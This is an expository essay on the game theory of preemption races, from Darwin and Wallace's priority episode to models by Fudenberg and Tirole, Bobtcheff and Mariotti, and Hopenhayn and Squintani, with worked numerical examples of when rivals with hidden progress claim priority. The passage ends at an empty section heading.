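# Preemption races in which each rival sees only its own progress

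## What a preemption race is and what can be hidden in it

A preemption race is a contest in which each competitor chooses when to stop improving its work and claim priority, and the first to claim does better than the rest. The claim is irreversible, such as publishing a theory, filing a patent or releasing a product. Economists study these races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Waiting makes the work better or cheaper, but it also gives rivals time to claim first. In science and much of industry, competitors have to decide when to claim without seeing how far the others have got.

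Charles Darwin waited about twenty years to publish his theory of natural selection. He had a manuscript sketch of it by 1842 and, by 1844, a copy that his friend the botanist Joseph Hooker read, but he published neither. When the geologist Charles Lyell pressed him to bring out a short version, Darwin replied in a letter of 3 May 1856 that a fair sketch was impossible because every proposition needed so many facts to support it. "I rather hate the idea of writing for priority", he wrote, admitting in the same sentence that it would vex him if anyone published his doctrines first. Eight days later he conceded to Hooker that a short essay might also take the novelty and value from the larger book he planned.

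On 18 June 1858 Darwin received an essay from Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist working in the Moluccas, that set out the same theory as his own. He told Lyell that day that Wallace could not have made a better abstract of the 1842 manuscript if he had owned a copy, and that all his own originality would be "smashed". On 25 June he wrote to Lyell that he would be "extremely glad now" to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages, which he had called impossible two years before. He hesitated on grounds of honour, because his only reason for publishing, he admitted in a postscript of 26 June, was "privately knowing that Wallace is in the field". Lyell and Hooker settled the matter by sending both men's papers to the Linnean Society, whose secretary read them out on 1 July under the title *On the Tendency of Species to form Varieties* (1858).

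*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) introduces its model of academic competition with this episode, which illustrates the dilemma well but does not fit the model neatly. Wallace sent his unpublished work to his own competitor, which no player in a model would do, and the two men then shared the claim. The claim also drew little attention. According to the Linnean Society's *160th anniversary of the presentation of "On the tendency of Species to form Varieties"* (2018), the society's president looked back on the year and found no striking discoveries in it. The significance of the meeting became clear only when Darwin's book came out, so the slow accumulation of evidence had a value that a twelve-page sketch could not capture.

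### The terms

First-mover advantage is the gap between what the first claimant gets and what a later one gets. It may be partial, as when the second steelworks to install a better furnace still saves money, or total, as when two inventors seek one patent. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, call a game one of preemption when it combines this advantage with a payoff that grows with delay. Everybody would claim at once if delay brought no gain, and would wait for the date that suited them if being first brought no advantage.

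A breakthrough is the moment a competitor first has something it could claim. From then on, it can choose when to claim it. F(t) is the probability that a competitor has had its breakthrough by time t, and F′ is the speed at which that probability rises. The breakthrough rate, which statisticians call a hazard rate, is F′/(1 − F), the chance per unit of time that a competitor still without a breakthrough gets one. When this rate is constant, it is written λ. A laboratory with λ = 10% a year and no breakthrough yet has roughly one chance in ten of getting one in the coming year, however long it has already tried, and about an even chance of getting one within seven years.

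An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each competitor, such that nobody could do better by changing plan while the others keep to theirs. When competitors have private information, each needs a plan for every situation it might privately be in, and must revise its beliefs about the rival sensibly as time passes. Suppose two biologists each plan to publish two years after a breakthrough. That is an equilibrium if neither would gain by choosing a different delay, such as eighteen months or thirty, given the chance that the other already has the result but hasn't published it. Until one of them publishes, neither can be sure whether the other has no result or is still preparing a manuscript.

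### What a competitor may not know about a rival

The most basic uncertainty is whether the rival has anything to claim. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010), in *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, give the example of an academic who has a promising idea, searches the literature and finds nothing. Somebody else may already have the idea and be waiting for the right time to publish, or may get it next month. The academic learns of a competitor only when the competitor publishes first. Darwin was in this position until June 1858. He had read with interest an earlier paper by Wallace on species, but he did not know that Wallace had also thought of natural selection.

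A competitor can also know that a rival has something without knowing how good it is. For example, two firms may each have a working battery and keep improving it in secret. The hidden quantity is the state of the rival's unclaimed work, which changes over time, and the danger of an early claim depends on how far that work has advanced.

A rival can also hide what it has learned about whether the project is worth doing at all. A drug company may have run a trial that failed and told nobody. Its competitor, seeing no product, might think the opportunity is still open when there is none. Hoppe's (2002) survey of the economic models, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, describes an early model by Mamer and McCardle in which two rivals each pay for private observations of a technology's unknown value. But the information arrives instantly, so the model can't address when to move.

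A rival's silence supports opposite inferences depending on what is hidden. It may mean that a rival with hidden progress is preparing a strong claim, or that a rival with hidden findings about the project's worth has learned that there is nothing to win. Seeing how far a rival has got is also different from seeing whether it has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the latter kind of openness.

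### Two meanings of "faster"

People who worry that competition makes researchers or firms release too fast may mean that the claim comes at an earlier date, or that the work is less mature when the claim comes. Darwin's dozen pages would have been both earlier and thinner than his book, so both complaints would apply to them.

An earlier claim can be more mature than a later one. Suppose one researcher has a breakthrough in year 2 and lets it mature for five years, while another, in a more crowded field, has hers in year 10 and publishes within twelve months. The first claim comes in year 7 and the second in year 11, but the first has had more time to mature. Bobtcheff and colleagues build their model so that this can happen. In it, the payoff depends on the maturation delay, which is the time between breakthrough and claim. Where breakthroughs become more frequent as a field ages, latecomers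 rush out what the economists call "quick-and-dirty" papers.

In the older models of technology adoption, by contrast, the payoff depends only on the date. The opportunity matures by itself, as equipment gets cheaper or demand grows, and is equally mature for anyone who takes it up in year 20. Moving earlier therefore always means taking up a less mature opportunity.

### Two dates to measure against

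Hidden progress needs something to compare it with, and the literature supplies two reference points in which nothing about the rival's capabilities is hidden. Both come out of one payoff function, in the version that Bobtcheff and Mariotti use. Two firms consider entering a market with room for only one of them. Entry costs C, once. The market would yield a profit of P a year today, and that figure grows at a rate μ. Firms discount the future at a rate r, larger than μ. A firm that enters first at time t gets, in today's money,

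L(t) = e^(−rt) [ e^(μt) P/(r − μ) − C ],

and the other firm gets nothing. The first term in the brackets is the value at time t of all later profits. The second is the cost of getting them.

Take r = 10%, μ = 5%, and a cost of forty times today's annual profit, so that P = 1, C = 40 and (r − μ)C/P = 2. A firm that entered today would pay 40 for a stream of profits worth 20. As the market grows, the sum improves:

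| Year of entry | Value of later profits at that date | Cost | L(t), in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 13.9 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 54.4 | 40 | 1.9 |
| 27.7 | 80 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 35 | 115.1 | 40 | 2.3 |

T1 is the date at which entry first breaks even. It solves e^(μT1) = (r − μ)C/P = 2, which gives about 13.9 years. T2 is the date at which L(t) peaks, which is when a firm would enter if it had no rival. Waiting one more year forgoes that year's profit and saves a year's interest on the cost, so the firm should stop waiting when the two are equal. This happens when P e^(μT2) = rC, or e^(μT2) = 4, which gives about 27.7 years.

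Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, studied firms that fix their adoption dates in advance. Hoppe points out that this amounts to assuming infinitely long information lags, so neither firm ever hears of the other's move in time to respond. In the example, one firm commits to T2 and the other stays out. The second firm cannot break even at any entry date, because the committed firm arrives in year 27.7 regardless and a price war then wipes out both firms' profits. If the second firm entered in year 13.9, for instance, it would pay a cost worth 10 in today's money and collect profits worth only 5 before the price war began.

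Without the commitment, the result reverses. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let each firm watch the other and react. A firm that sees its rival enter now stays out, so the early entrant keeps the market. Suppose both firms plan to enter at T2. By entering a year sooner, one of them could secure the market while giving up only about a quarter of one per cent of the prize (earning 2.493 instead of 2.5). But the other firm can work this out too, and would enter sooner still. This process, called unravelling, moves entry earlier, with each step giving up a little to gain a lot, until year 13.9, when being first is worth no more than being second. One firm enters then, at T1, and earns nothing, so the 2.5 available from waiting is lost. Economists call this loss rent dissipation, where a rent is profit above what it takes to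 make someone act.

That argument doesn't require greed or error, but it does require some conditions. In the 1985 model, a follower may also adopt later and profit, so the unravelling stops where leading and following are equally profitable, and that profit need not be zero. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preempting is small enough, both firms can hold out for a late joint adoption that suits them better. The equality of payoffs does not generally hold with three or more firms. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show one way a third firm can change the race. Competition to avoid being last can bring the second investment so far forward that no firm finds it worth paying extra to be first, and two firms invest at the same instant.

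The equilibrium at T1 also poses a technical difficulty. A firm will adopt at T1 for no gain only if the slightest delay would hand the market to its rival, but continuous time has no "next moment" at which the rival could step in. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, complain that applied work tends to overlook this problem. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) solved it with an unconventional kind of randomised strategy. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, later checked their answer by letting firms move only on a grid of separate dates. Each grid has exactly one equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy. As the grid gets finer, these equilibria converge on the 1985 result, in which the first adoption happens at the break-even point and each firm is equally likely to make it.

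It is less clear whether people behave that way. *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) cites experiments by McKelvey and Palfrey on the centipede game, in which two players take turns either grabbing the larger share of a growing pot or passing. Under full unravelling, the first player would grab at the first move, but this happened in 37 of 662 games. A small suspicion that the opponent was an altruist who would never grab first explained the data very well, though players who do not reason that many steps back might produce much the same pattern.

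Hendricks's own model puts a suspicion of this sort into the adoption race. Each firm thinks there is some chance q that its rival is an imitator, unable to go first. A firm that could go first then gains by holding back and passing for an imitator, so the unravelling is never quite complete, however small q is. How long the firms wait depends on what the loser gets. If the leader's payoff rises with time at a steady rate a and the follower's at a rate b, both firms wait for a fraction q^((a−b)/a) of the interval between the break-even date and the best one. With q = 1% and b at four-fifths of a, that is about 40% of the interval. If the loser gets nothing, b is zero and the same doubt makes them wait for only 1% of it. In a winner-take-all race, then, a small doubt has little effect, and rivals must hide more from each other if secrecy is to protect much of the value of waiting.

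Bobtcheff and Mariotti keep the payoff function above but suppose that each firm gets its chance to enter at a random, secret time. These chances arrive at a constant rate λ, the breakthrough rate, which affects how long a firm waits before entering. As λ shrinks towards zero, a firm that has its chance can almost ignore the possibility of a rival, so it waits until T2, like Reinganum's committed firm. As λ grows without limit, each firm becomes sure that it has a competitor able to enter from the start, and entry moves back to T1.

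## A secret breakthrough and how long to let it mature

Most races lie between those two limits. In these races, a firm that has had its breakthrough must weigh the growth of the prize against the chance that an unseen rival takes all of it. In the market example, a firm claims the prize by entering, and it can observe only that nobody has entered yet.

Suppose for the moment that the rival would enter as soon as it had a breakthrough. A firm that plans to enter at date t then wins L(t) only if the rival's breakthrough comes after t, which has probability 1 − F(t). So it wants the date at which

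[1 − F(t)] L(t)

is largest. Waiting a moment longer adds L′ to the prize. It costs the whole prize, L, if the rival breaks through in that moment, and the chance of that is F′/(1 − F). The gain and the expected loss balance at a date that Bobtcheff and Mariotti call T2*, where

L′(T2*)/L(T2*) = F′(T2*)/[1 − F(T2*)].

The left side is the growth rate of the prize, and the right side is the breakthrough rate. T2* always comes before T2, because at T2 the prize has stopped growing but the danger of being preempted remains.

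For the market described above, the growth rate of the prize is (4 − x)/[20(x − 2)], where x = e^(μt) is the factor by which the market has grown since year 0. This rate equals the breakthrough rate of 0.1 a year at x = 8/3, which the market reaches after 19.6 years. From then on, a firm enters as soon as it has its breakthrough. It knows it is ahead, since a rival with an earlier breakthrough would already have entered, but the prize no longer grows fast enough to offset the risk that the rival breaks through while the firm waits.

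### Why early firms spread their claims

Immediate entry cannot be the rule before T2*. In year 16 the prize is growing at 39% a year, so a firm whose rival entered as soon as it had a breakthrough would gain 39% a year by waiting and risk only 10%. Both firms would therefore wait until year 19.6. But then they might enter at the same instant, which would ruin them both, and either could avoid that danger by entering a day sooner. Entry dates therefore have to spread over an interval, which will happen only if every date in the interval is worth the same to the firms.

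Write G(t) for the probability that a given firm has entered by date t. A firm that plans to enter at t expects [1 − G(t)] L(t), and this must be constant across the interval. On the interval's first day, T1*, nobody has entered yet, so G is zero and the firm collects L(T1*) for certain. By its last day, T2*, every firm with an earlier breakthrough has entered, so G equals F. Setting the two payoffs equal gives

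L(T1*) = [1 − F(T2*)] L(T2*).

At T2* the prize is worth 1.875 in today's money, and the chance that the rival has still had no breakthrough is 14.1%, so the expected value is 0.264. L(t) first reaches 0.264 in year 14.4. A firm with an early breakthrough can therefore take a small prize for certain in year 14.4, wait until T2* in year 19.6 for a one-in-seven chance at a prize seven times larger, or choose any date in between.

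The expected payoff is about a tenth of the 2.5 that a firm without a rival would earn. That is still better than full unravelling, which leaves nothing, but how much better depends heavily on the breakthrough rate:

| Breakthrough rate | Earliest entry (T1*) | Immediate entry from (T2*) | Expected payoff with a breakthrough before T1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | year 19.8 | year 26.0 | 1.91 |
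| 10% a year | year 14.4 | year 19.6 | 0.26 |
| 100% a year | year 13.9 | year 14.8 | almost 0 |

Secrecy protects three quarters of the value of waiting if a rival would need a century on average to make its own breakthrough. It protects none of that value if the rival would need only a year, because the rival is then practically certain to be ready by the time the market matures.

Because firms are indifferent between entry dates, more than one pattern of behaviour produces the required spread. In one, the firm with the older breakthrough always enters first. A firm that broke through in year 0 enters in year 14.4, one that broke through in year 6.8 enters in year 15, and one that broke through in year 12.4 enters in year 16. In another, every firm with a breakthrough picks its entry date at random in the same way, however long it has held the breakthrough. Bobtcheff and Mariotti prove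 that the distribution of entry dates is the same in every equilibrium, but they prefer the random version because the age of a breakthrough doesn't affect what it earns in this market. If firms behave this way, the second firm to break through can win the prize.

### What a rival can infer from silence

A firm stays indifferent only if its rival enters at exactly the rate at which the prize grows. Just after the break-even date the prize grows very fast in proportion, because it starts from almost nothing. So entry is most intense at the start of the interval and then slackens. With two firms, the rate of a first entry is twice L′/L up to T2* and twice the breakthrough rate afterwards:

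| Year | Rate of a first entry, per year | Chance that the rival has nothing, if nobody has entered |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 3.5 | 24% |
| 15 | 1.6 | 44% |
| 16 | 0.79 | 70% |
| 17 | 0.49 | 86% |
| 18 | 0.34 | 95% |
| 19.6 | 0.20 | 100% |

After year 19.6 the rate stays at 0.20, because breakthroughs in the example arrive at a constant rate. In a field where breakthroughs become more frequent, the 0.20 rate would rise again. Bobtcheff and Mariotti conclude that patenting in a new field should follow a U-shape over time, with an early rush by those who had held back breakthroughs, a lull, and then a rise as newcomers patent whatever they find.

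The last column of the table shows the believed chance that the rival has no breakthrough. This chance falls as time passes, from 100% in year 0 to 37% in year 10 and 24% in year 14.4. Until then, the rival's failure to enter is not evidence either way, since nobody would enter that early with or without a breakthrough. After year 14.4, a rival with a breakthrough would probably have entered already, so each month without entry raises the chance that it has none. The chance reaches 100% by year 19.6.

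A firm with a breakthrough gains when its rival believes it has none, because the rival then feels safe to wait. Hendricks described this motive in his adoption race, where a firm able to go first poses as an imitator. His firms are innovators or imitators from the outset, so only their conduct can change what a rival believes, and a reputation neither grows nor shrinks on average. When breakthroughs arrive over time, it shrinks on average. If a firm has a 70% reputation for having nothing in year 16, then by year 17 it has either entered, which takes the reputation to zero, or stayed quiet, which raises it to 86%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cases average 63%, because a firm that had nothing in year 16 may have found something since. Bobtcheff and Mariotti say that reputations erode, and this is why no firm in their race holds a breakthrough past T2*, while an innovator in Hendricks's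 race may wait until T2.

### When the work itself has to mature

In the market example, only the calendar date affects the prize. Bobtcheff and Mariotti noted at the end of their paper that this suits a scientific theory badly, because an academic project's value depends on how long its author has been working on it.

Bobtcheff and colleagues rebuilt the race so that each rival sees only its own progress. A public event, such as a pioneering discovery, opens a field at date zero. Two researchers then wait for breakthroughs, which arrive randomly and independently. A researcher who has one chooses how long to let it mature, m, and then publishes. If she publishes first, she gets a payoff of L(m), valued at the date of her breakthrough. Otherwise she gets nothing. L is zero for a raw idea, rises as the idea matures, peaks at a delay of M, and then falls because even a better paper isn't worth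 the extra wait. A researcher with no rival would wait M.

The independence assumption is strong. If an idea has become easier for everyone to find, a researcher's own success is a sign that someone else will soon succeed too, so she should worry more than she does in this model.

To find the best delay, suppose that she broke through at date τ and plans to publish at date t, so that m = t − τ. Let φ(t) be the breakthrough date of a rival who publishes at t. The rival will not have published before t as long as her breakthrough comes after φ(t), so our researcher wants the largest value of

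[1 − F(φ(t))] L(t − τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

L′(m)/L(m) = φ′(t) F′(φ(t))/[1 − F(φ(t))].

The rule is the same as in the market: stop when the growth rate of the payoff has fallen to the rate at which the rival claims. If the breakthrough rate is a constant λ and the rival always waits equally long, her papers appear at the same rate as her breakthroughs, only later. Then φ′ is 1, and the equilibrium delay Mλ solves

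L′(Mλ)/L(Mλ) = λ.

The 2013 draft has a worked example. Finishing a project costs 1, its gross value grows from 1 at a rate μ, and researchers discount the future at a rate r, so that L(m) = e^(−rm)(e^(μm) − 1). The solution is

Mλ = (1/μ) ln[(λ + r)/(λ + r − μ)].

Setting λ to zero gives the formula for M, so a rival has the same effect on the delay as a rise in the discount rate from r to r + λ. If r = 10% and μ = 5%, a researcher without a rival lets her idea mature for 13.86 years. (T1 in the market example has the same value, 20 ln 2, by coincidence.) If each researcher needs a year on average to have a breakthrough, so that λ = 1, the delay drops to 0.93 years, and a researcher's expected payoff at the outset drops to 9.1% of what it would be without a rival.

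Part of that drop is unavoidable because two people share one prize, which alone would cut the payoff to about 52% of a monopolist's. The rest, a little under half of the loss, comes from haste, and the two could avoid it if they agreed to wait. The winning paper is worth only 17% of what it would have been worth with a full 13.86 years of work.

Bobtcheff and colleagues choose λ = 1 because they think it realistic for breakthrough rates to be large compared with interest and growth rates. They do not estimate it from data, and the result is sensitive to it:

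| Breakthrough rate | Maturation delay | Value of the winning paper, against one matured for 13.86 years | Expected payoff at the outset | Same, as a share of a monopolist's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 12.1 years | 99% | 0.021 | 91% |
| 10% a year | 5.8 years | 75% | 0.063 | 50% |
| 100% a year | 0.93 years | 17% | 0.021 | 9.1% |

At a rate of 10%, researchers cut the delay by more than half and lose only a quarter of the value, because L is fairly flat near its peak. Surprisingly, the fourth column shows that a researcher who expects a breakthrough once a century does exactly as well out of the race as one who expects it once a year, provided that her rival is equally slow. Making breakthroughs a hundred times as often brings the prize much nearer, but researchers then let them mature for less time, which cancels the entire benefit.

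L measures the researcher's payoff. With λ = 1, the world gets the idea almost thirteen years sooner than a monopolist would have released it. That may be worth a good deal to readers, but the model leaves out their payoff.

Claiming priority early can delay publication. In another version of the example, submitting a paper secures priority, but referees take longer over a rough manuscript than a finished one. With the same discount and breakthrough rates, researchers cut the time before submission by 91%, but the total time from breakthrough to publication becomes about two and a half times as long.

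### Who wins, and why there is only one equilibrium

Competition greatly reduces quality in this model, but it does not change who publishes first. On any given day, the researcher with the older idea has the more mature manuscript, so another month of work adds proportionally less to it and she would lose more if scooped. If a newcomer to the idea is ready to publish that day, the researcher who has had it longer must be at least as ready. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that in equilibrium researchers publish in the order of their breakthroughs, with no ties. Two researchers who both felt safe enough to wait the full M years would publish in the same order. Hurrying therefore doesn't let either take priority from the other, but a researcher who stopped hurrying alone would risk being scooped.

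This differs from the market with random entry dates, where a late starter could overtake an earlier one. It depends on the researchers being equally able.

One might expect such a race to have several equilibria. If my rival waits longer, I can afford to wait longer as well, and in many games that kind of mutual encouragement supports a patient convention and a hasty one side by side. Here there is only one equilibrium, and rewriting the condition for the best delay shows why. If m(τ) is the delay of someone who breaks through at date τ, then

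m′(τ) = [F′/(1 − F)] L(m)/L′(m) − 1.

In the example with λ = 1, the right-hand side is zero at a delay of 0.93 years, so the delay stays constant. Waiting a full year would make sense for the first researchers in the field only if their rivals published fewer than one paper a year, which would happen only if each later breakthrough were delayed longer than the one before. Delays would have to lengthen by about a month a year at first, and then ever faster. Eventually somebody would have to wait more than 13.86 years, which nobody would do even without a rival. Starting below 0.93 years also fails, because delays would shrink to zero, and a paper with no time to mature is worth nothing.

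The general proof, in the later version by Bobtcheff and colleagues, uses the same drift. It requires that the best delay without a rival does not grow forever and that L curves sharply enough as it approaches its peak. Any two candidate equilibria then move apart at a speed that depends on the breakthrough rate. Because everyone eventually has a breakthrough, the accumulated rate grows without limit, and so does the gap between them.

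In this model, a field cannot keep up a custom of slow, careful publication merely because everybody expects everybody else to follow it. Some later researcher would always have a reason to break the custom, and anticipating this gives each earlier researcher a reason to break it too, back to the first. The argument covers a single race between strangers, not researchers who meet again and can punish a hasty colleague.

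### Fields that heat up or cool down

If breakthroughs become more frequent over time, each later idea gets less time to mature, and if they become rarer, it gets more. If the rate settles at some level, the delay settles at the constant-rate solution for that level. If the rate grows without limit, the delay falls to zero, because the innovation has become so obvious that whoever finds it must publish immediately. If interest in the field dies away, the delay approaches M, and the few researchers who are left work as if they had no rivals.

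Researchers look ahead, so these changes affect their behavior before they happen. Someone with a breakthrough today may publish before the many new rivals arrive and never compete with them. She still hurries a little, because her current rivals include people who will face the newcomers and are already hurrying.

Bobtcheff and colleagues apply this to scientific careers. If researchers become more inventive with experience, fear of preemption rises as a cohort ages, so its best-developed work comes early. If they are most inventive when young, the fear is greatest at the start, so the best-developed work comes late. Historians of science have reported both patterns in different periods. The model can produce either pattern, depending on a rate that nobody observes, so finding one of them gives it little support.

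### Faster discovery against faster maturation

Scientific progress can mean more frequent breakthroughs, which shorten the delay at every date, or faster development of ideas, which lengthens it. Adding rivals also shortens the delay, because with N equal researchers the breakthrough rate in the formula becomes (N − 1)λ. The delay is 0.93 years whether a researcher faces ten rivals who each break through once a decade or one rival who does so once a year.

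A researcher delays publication longer when L′/L, the proportional growth of the payoff from one more month of work, is higher, because she has more reason to accept the risk of being scooped. The absolute size of the payoff makes no difference. Doubling L at every delay doubles both what she gains by waiting and what she stands to lose, so she publishes on the same day as before. To get better-developed work, a funder would have to reward maturity more steeply, for example by disproportionately rewarding publication in leading journals. Bobtcheff and colleagues work through a case of this kind and find longer delays.

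The effect of impatience is harder to predict. Impatient researchers publish sooner if waiting makes the paper more valuable, but they hold it back longer if waiting mainly shortens the time with referees, because they want to avoid a long delay at the journal. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore suggest that assistant professors working towards tenure should submit more polished papers than tenured colleagues. This holds only if the main benefit of polish is saving time with referees. In the worked example, where waiting raises the paper's value, doubling the discount rate to 20% cuts the delay from 0.93 to 0.85 years.

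Suppose journal editors and referees become better at improving rough papers, so that a month of polishing at home saves less time later. Researchers respond by submitting rougher papers. If breakthroughs are also becoming more frequent, the journals' improvement can increase the total time to publication. Bobtcheff and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for the slowdown at leading economics journals between 1970 and 2000, but they have not tested it against others.

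They also warn that a rise in patents per dollar of research spending can overstate the rise in real productivity, because researchers patent each invention sooner when they become more inventive.

Less time need not mean lower quality if the tools have improved meanwhile. In the version of their paper published in 2017, Bobtcheff and colleagues let quality depend both on how long a researcher works and on what technology she has. A researcher far from the technological frontier stays partly tied to the methods available when she had her breakthrough, while one close to it can adopt new methods as they appear. If the frontier advances at a slowing pace, being closer to it raises the quality of the finished work at every breakthrough date, and in some cases the researcher reaches that higher quality in less time. With technology held fixed, more frequent breakthroughs still lower quality,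 but they lower it less near the frontier.

The delay also depends on what the loser gets, which so far has been nothing. But a scooped researcher can often publish a follow-up or place her paper in a lesser journal. If that is worth V to her, she loses L − V instead of L when scooped, and the constant-rate condition becomes L′/(L − V) = λ. This lengthens the delay, as it does in Hendricks's race. In the example with λ = 1, if the loser gets half of what the winner gets, researchers wait 1.74 years instead of 0.93. Steep rewards for mature work also lengthen the delay, but consolation prizes flatten the rewards, so an institution that wants careful research cannot maximize both.

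### Unequal competitors

Suppose one researcher, the hare, has breakthroughs at a higher constant rate than the other, the tortoise. The tortoise hurries because the hare is a fast rival, while the hare can take her time. In the equilibrium that Bobtcheff and colleagues find, the two researchers wait equally long only if they break through at date zero. For later breakthroughs, the hare's delay grows with the breakthrough date and the tortoise's shrinks. This is the only equilibrium in which publication dates change smoothly with breakthrough dates, though the economists could not rule out others with jumps.

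Suppose the hare has a rate of 1 a year and the tortoise a rate of 0.1, with r and μ as before. For late breakthroughs, the hare's delay approaches 5.8 years and the tortoise's approaches 0.93. If the hare breaks through in some late year and the tortoise does so four years afterwards, the tortoise publishes about ten months before the hare and takes the credit. When researchers are unequal, therefore, competition can change who wins, in favour of the one who is slower to break through but quicker to publish afterwards.

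Within a group of rivals, then, the most inventive people should also publish the most mature work. Without competition, they would all wait M years and the difference would disappear. Between groups, the pattern reverses. Groups of more inventive people should publish less mature work, because each member faces a greater risk that a rival will publish first. Anybody testing the theory on data therefore has to know who is competing with whom.

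If the hare becomes faster still, the tortoise's work gets worse whatever the date of its breakthrough, which is how Bobtcheff and colleagues read the record of American mathematicians after their Soviet rivals arrived. The effect on the hare is mixed, because her rival is now more nervous and therefore more dangerous. If her breakthrough comes early, she has to publish sooner than before. If it comes late, her delay can get longer or shorter. With the numbers used here, it gets longer if her rate was already above 7% a year and shorter otherwise.

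Researchers can also be equally quick to discover but differ in how much their projects gain from more work. Bobtcheff and colleagues call the one whose project gains more the ant and the other the grasshopper. The ant again waits longer, but this time her advantage helps her rival. A grasshopper facing an ant is less afraid of being scooped than one facing another grasshopper, so she lets her ideas mature for longer. If the ant's project gains even more from extra work, the ant waits longer whenever her breakthrough comes, and the grasshopper also waits longer, at least when her own breakthrough comes early. A long-term grant to one laboratory can therefore improve a competitor's work, whereas making the same laboratory quicker at finding ideas would make the competitor's work worse.

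## Progress that keeps accumulating in secret

In the races described so far, a rival either has a breakthrough or doesn't, and an idea matures at a pace that everyone knows. But when two firms are improving a battery, advances come at unpredictable times and in unpredictable sizes, so after two years a rival's unclaimed battery may be excellent or hardly better than at the start. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, worked out when firms would claim in such a race.

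In the model, two firms start with nothing. Each makes improvements at random moments, at an average rate ρ, and each improvement raises the firm's state by a random amount. The state is the sum of all improvements so far, so it never falls. A firm sees its own state but not its rival's, and it pays a running cost c for as long as the race lasts. The firm that claims in state x gets u(x). The other gets a smaller payoff, which may depend on both states because the winner's invention often becomes the industry standard. Both firms discount the future at a rate r.

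Each firm in this race knows its rival's means of producing results but not the results themselves. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that the two firms have the same ρ and the same distribution of improvements, and that both know this. They argue that a company can hide a result more easily than the size of its laboratories, its budget or the names of its researchers.

In a simple case, improvements arrive once a year on average and add an average of 1 to the state. Their sizes are exponentially distributed, so small improvements are common and large ones rare. About 37% add more than 1, and 5% add more than 3. The first firm to claim receives a payoff equal to its state, u(x) = x, and the loser gets nothing. There is no running cost, and the discount rate is 10%. A firm without a rival that waited a year would gain 1 on average and lose 10% of x in interest, so it would claim once its state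 passed 10. That would take eleven years on average, and the invention would then be worth about 11.

Strictly speaking, the paper requires a claim to be worth a little even before any improvement, and the payoff to have a ceiling. The straight line must therefore start just above zero and flatten somewhere far above 10. Neither change noticeably affects the numbers below.

### What silence reveals about a rival's state

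A firm in this race observes only that its rival has not yet claimed. To judge the danger, it must work out which states of progress would have kept the rival silent at every earlier date. That depends on the rival's plan, which depends on how the rival interprets the firm's own silence. A firm may be willing to wait only because it thinks the rival feels safe, and the rival feels safe only if it thinks the firm does too. Each day of silence adds another condition to the calculation, which seems intractable at first.

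Hopenhayn and Squintani avoid this problem by looking for equilibria in which each firm claims as soon as its state reaches a threshold z(t) that falls continuously over time. Suppose the threshold was 10 at the start, was 2.2 after one year and is 1.7 now, after two years, and the rival has not yet claimed. The rival's state must have been below 10 at the start and below 2.2 a year ago, and it must be below 1.7 now. The last condition implies the earlier ones because a state never falls, so a rival that is below 1.7 today was also below 1.7 last year. The firm therefore needs to consider only today's threshold, not the whole history.

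Write F(t, y) for the probability that a firm's improvements add up to no more than y by time t, whether or not anybody has claimed. The probability that a silent rival's state is at most y is then

F(t, y) / F(t, z(t)).

After one year in the example, 84% of firms would have a state below 2.2, and 37% would have had no improvement. The probability that a silent rival has had no improvement is therefore 37/84, or 44%.

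This shortcut works only if the threshold falls over time and the state never does. If the threshold had risen from 2 to 3 over the past year, a silent rival would have to be below 3 now and also have been below 2 a year ago, and the older condition would still limit how far it could have got. If batteries could get worse, a rival below today's threshold might have been above last year's and claimed then, so checking only today's threshold would no longer be enough.

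### The equation for the threshold

Let V(x, t) be the value of still being in the race at time t with a state of x, when the rival has not claimed. If the loser gets nothing, it satisfies

rV = −c + ∂V/∂t + ρE[V(x + w, t) − V(x, t)] − s(t)V − j(t)V.

The left side is the return the firm needs on V to justify waiting. The right side has the running cost, followed by four sources of change. The first, ∂V/∂t, is the effect of time passing while neither firm improves or claims. It is usually a loss, because the rival becomes more dangerous. The second is the rate of the firm's own improvements times their average benefit, where w is the size of an improvement and E denotes an average.

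The last two terms cover the ways in which the rival can end the race. It may claim without having improved at all, because the threshold has dropped to meet its state. The rate at which this happens is

s(t) = −z′(t) f(t, z) / F(t, z),

which is the speed of the threshold's fall multiplied by the density of silent rivals just beneath it (f is the density that belongs to F). Alternatively, an improvement may carry the rival over the threshold. The rate of that is j(t), which equals ρ times the probability that the rival's next improvement is big enough, averaged over all the states it might be in. Where the loser gets something, the firm loses only the difference between V and that consolation.

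Two conditions hold at the threshold. A firm there is indifferent between claiming and waiting, so V equals u(z). An instant's delay also leaves V unchanged there, because u does not depend on the date, so ∂V/∂t is zero. And since the threshold only falls, a firm that stands at it and then improves will claim at once and get u(z + w). Putting all this into the equation and isolating the slope of the threshold gives

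z′(t) u(z) f(t, z)/F(t, z) = [r + j(t)] u(z) + c − ρE[u(z + w) − u(z)].

The left side is just −s(t)u(z), so the same equation can be written as

ρE[u(z + w) − u(z)] − c = [r + s(t) + j(t)] u(z).

This is the same rule as for the maturing idea, with a running cost added. A firm should claim once the expected improvement in its prize, minus the running cost, no longer makes up for interest and the danger that the rival claims first. Unlike in that case, the danger here depends on how fast the threshold itself is falling.

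The equation has no given starting point. At time zero no firm's state is near the threshold, so f is zero and the slope could be anything. Most candidate solutions also fail later. One that is slightly too high at some date turns upwards, and one that is slightly too low falls below every level at which claiming makes sense. Hopenhayn and Squintani therefore construct the threshold backwards. They take a solution that is well-behaved up to a distant date, show that it falls at every earlier date, and then let that distant date go to infinity. This requires that u have no increasing returns, that a firm's own state matter to it at least as much when it wins as when it loses, and that payoffs make firms willing to enter the race but not to stay in it forever.

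### How fast the threshold falls

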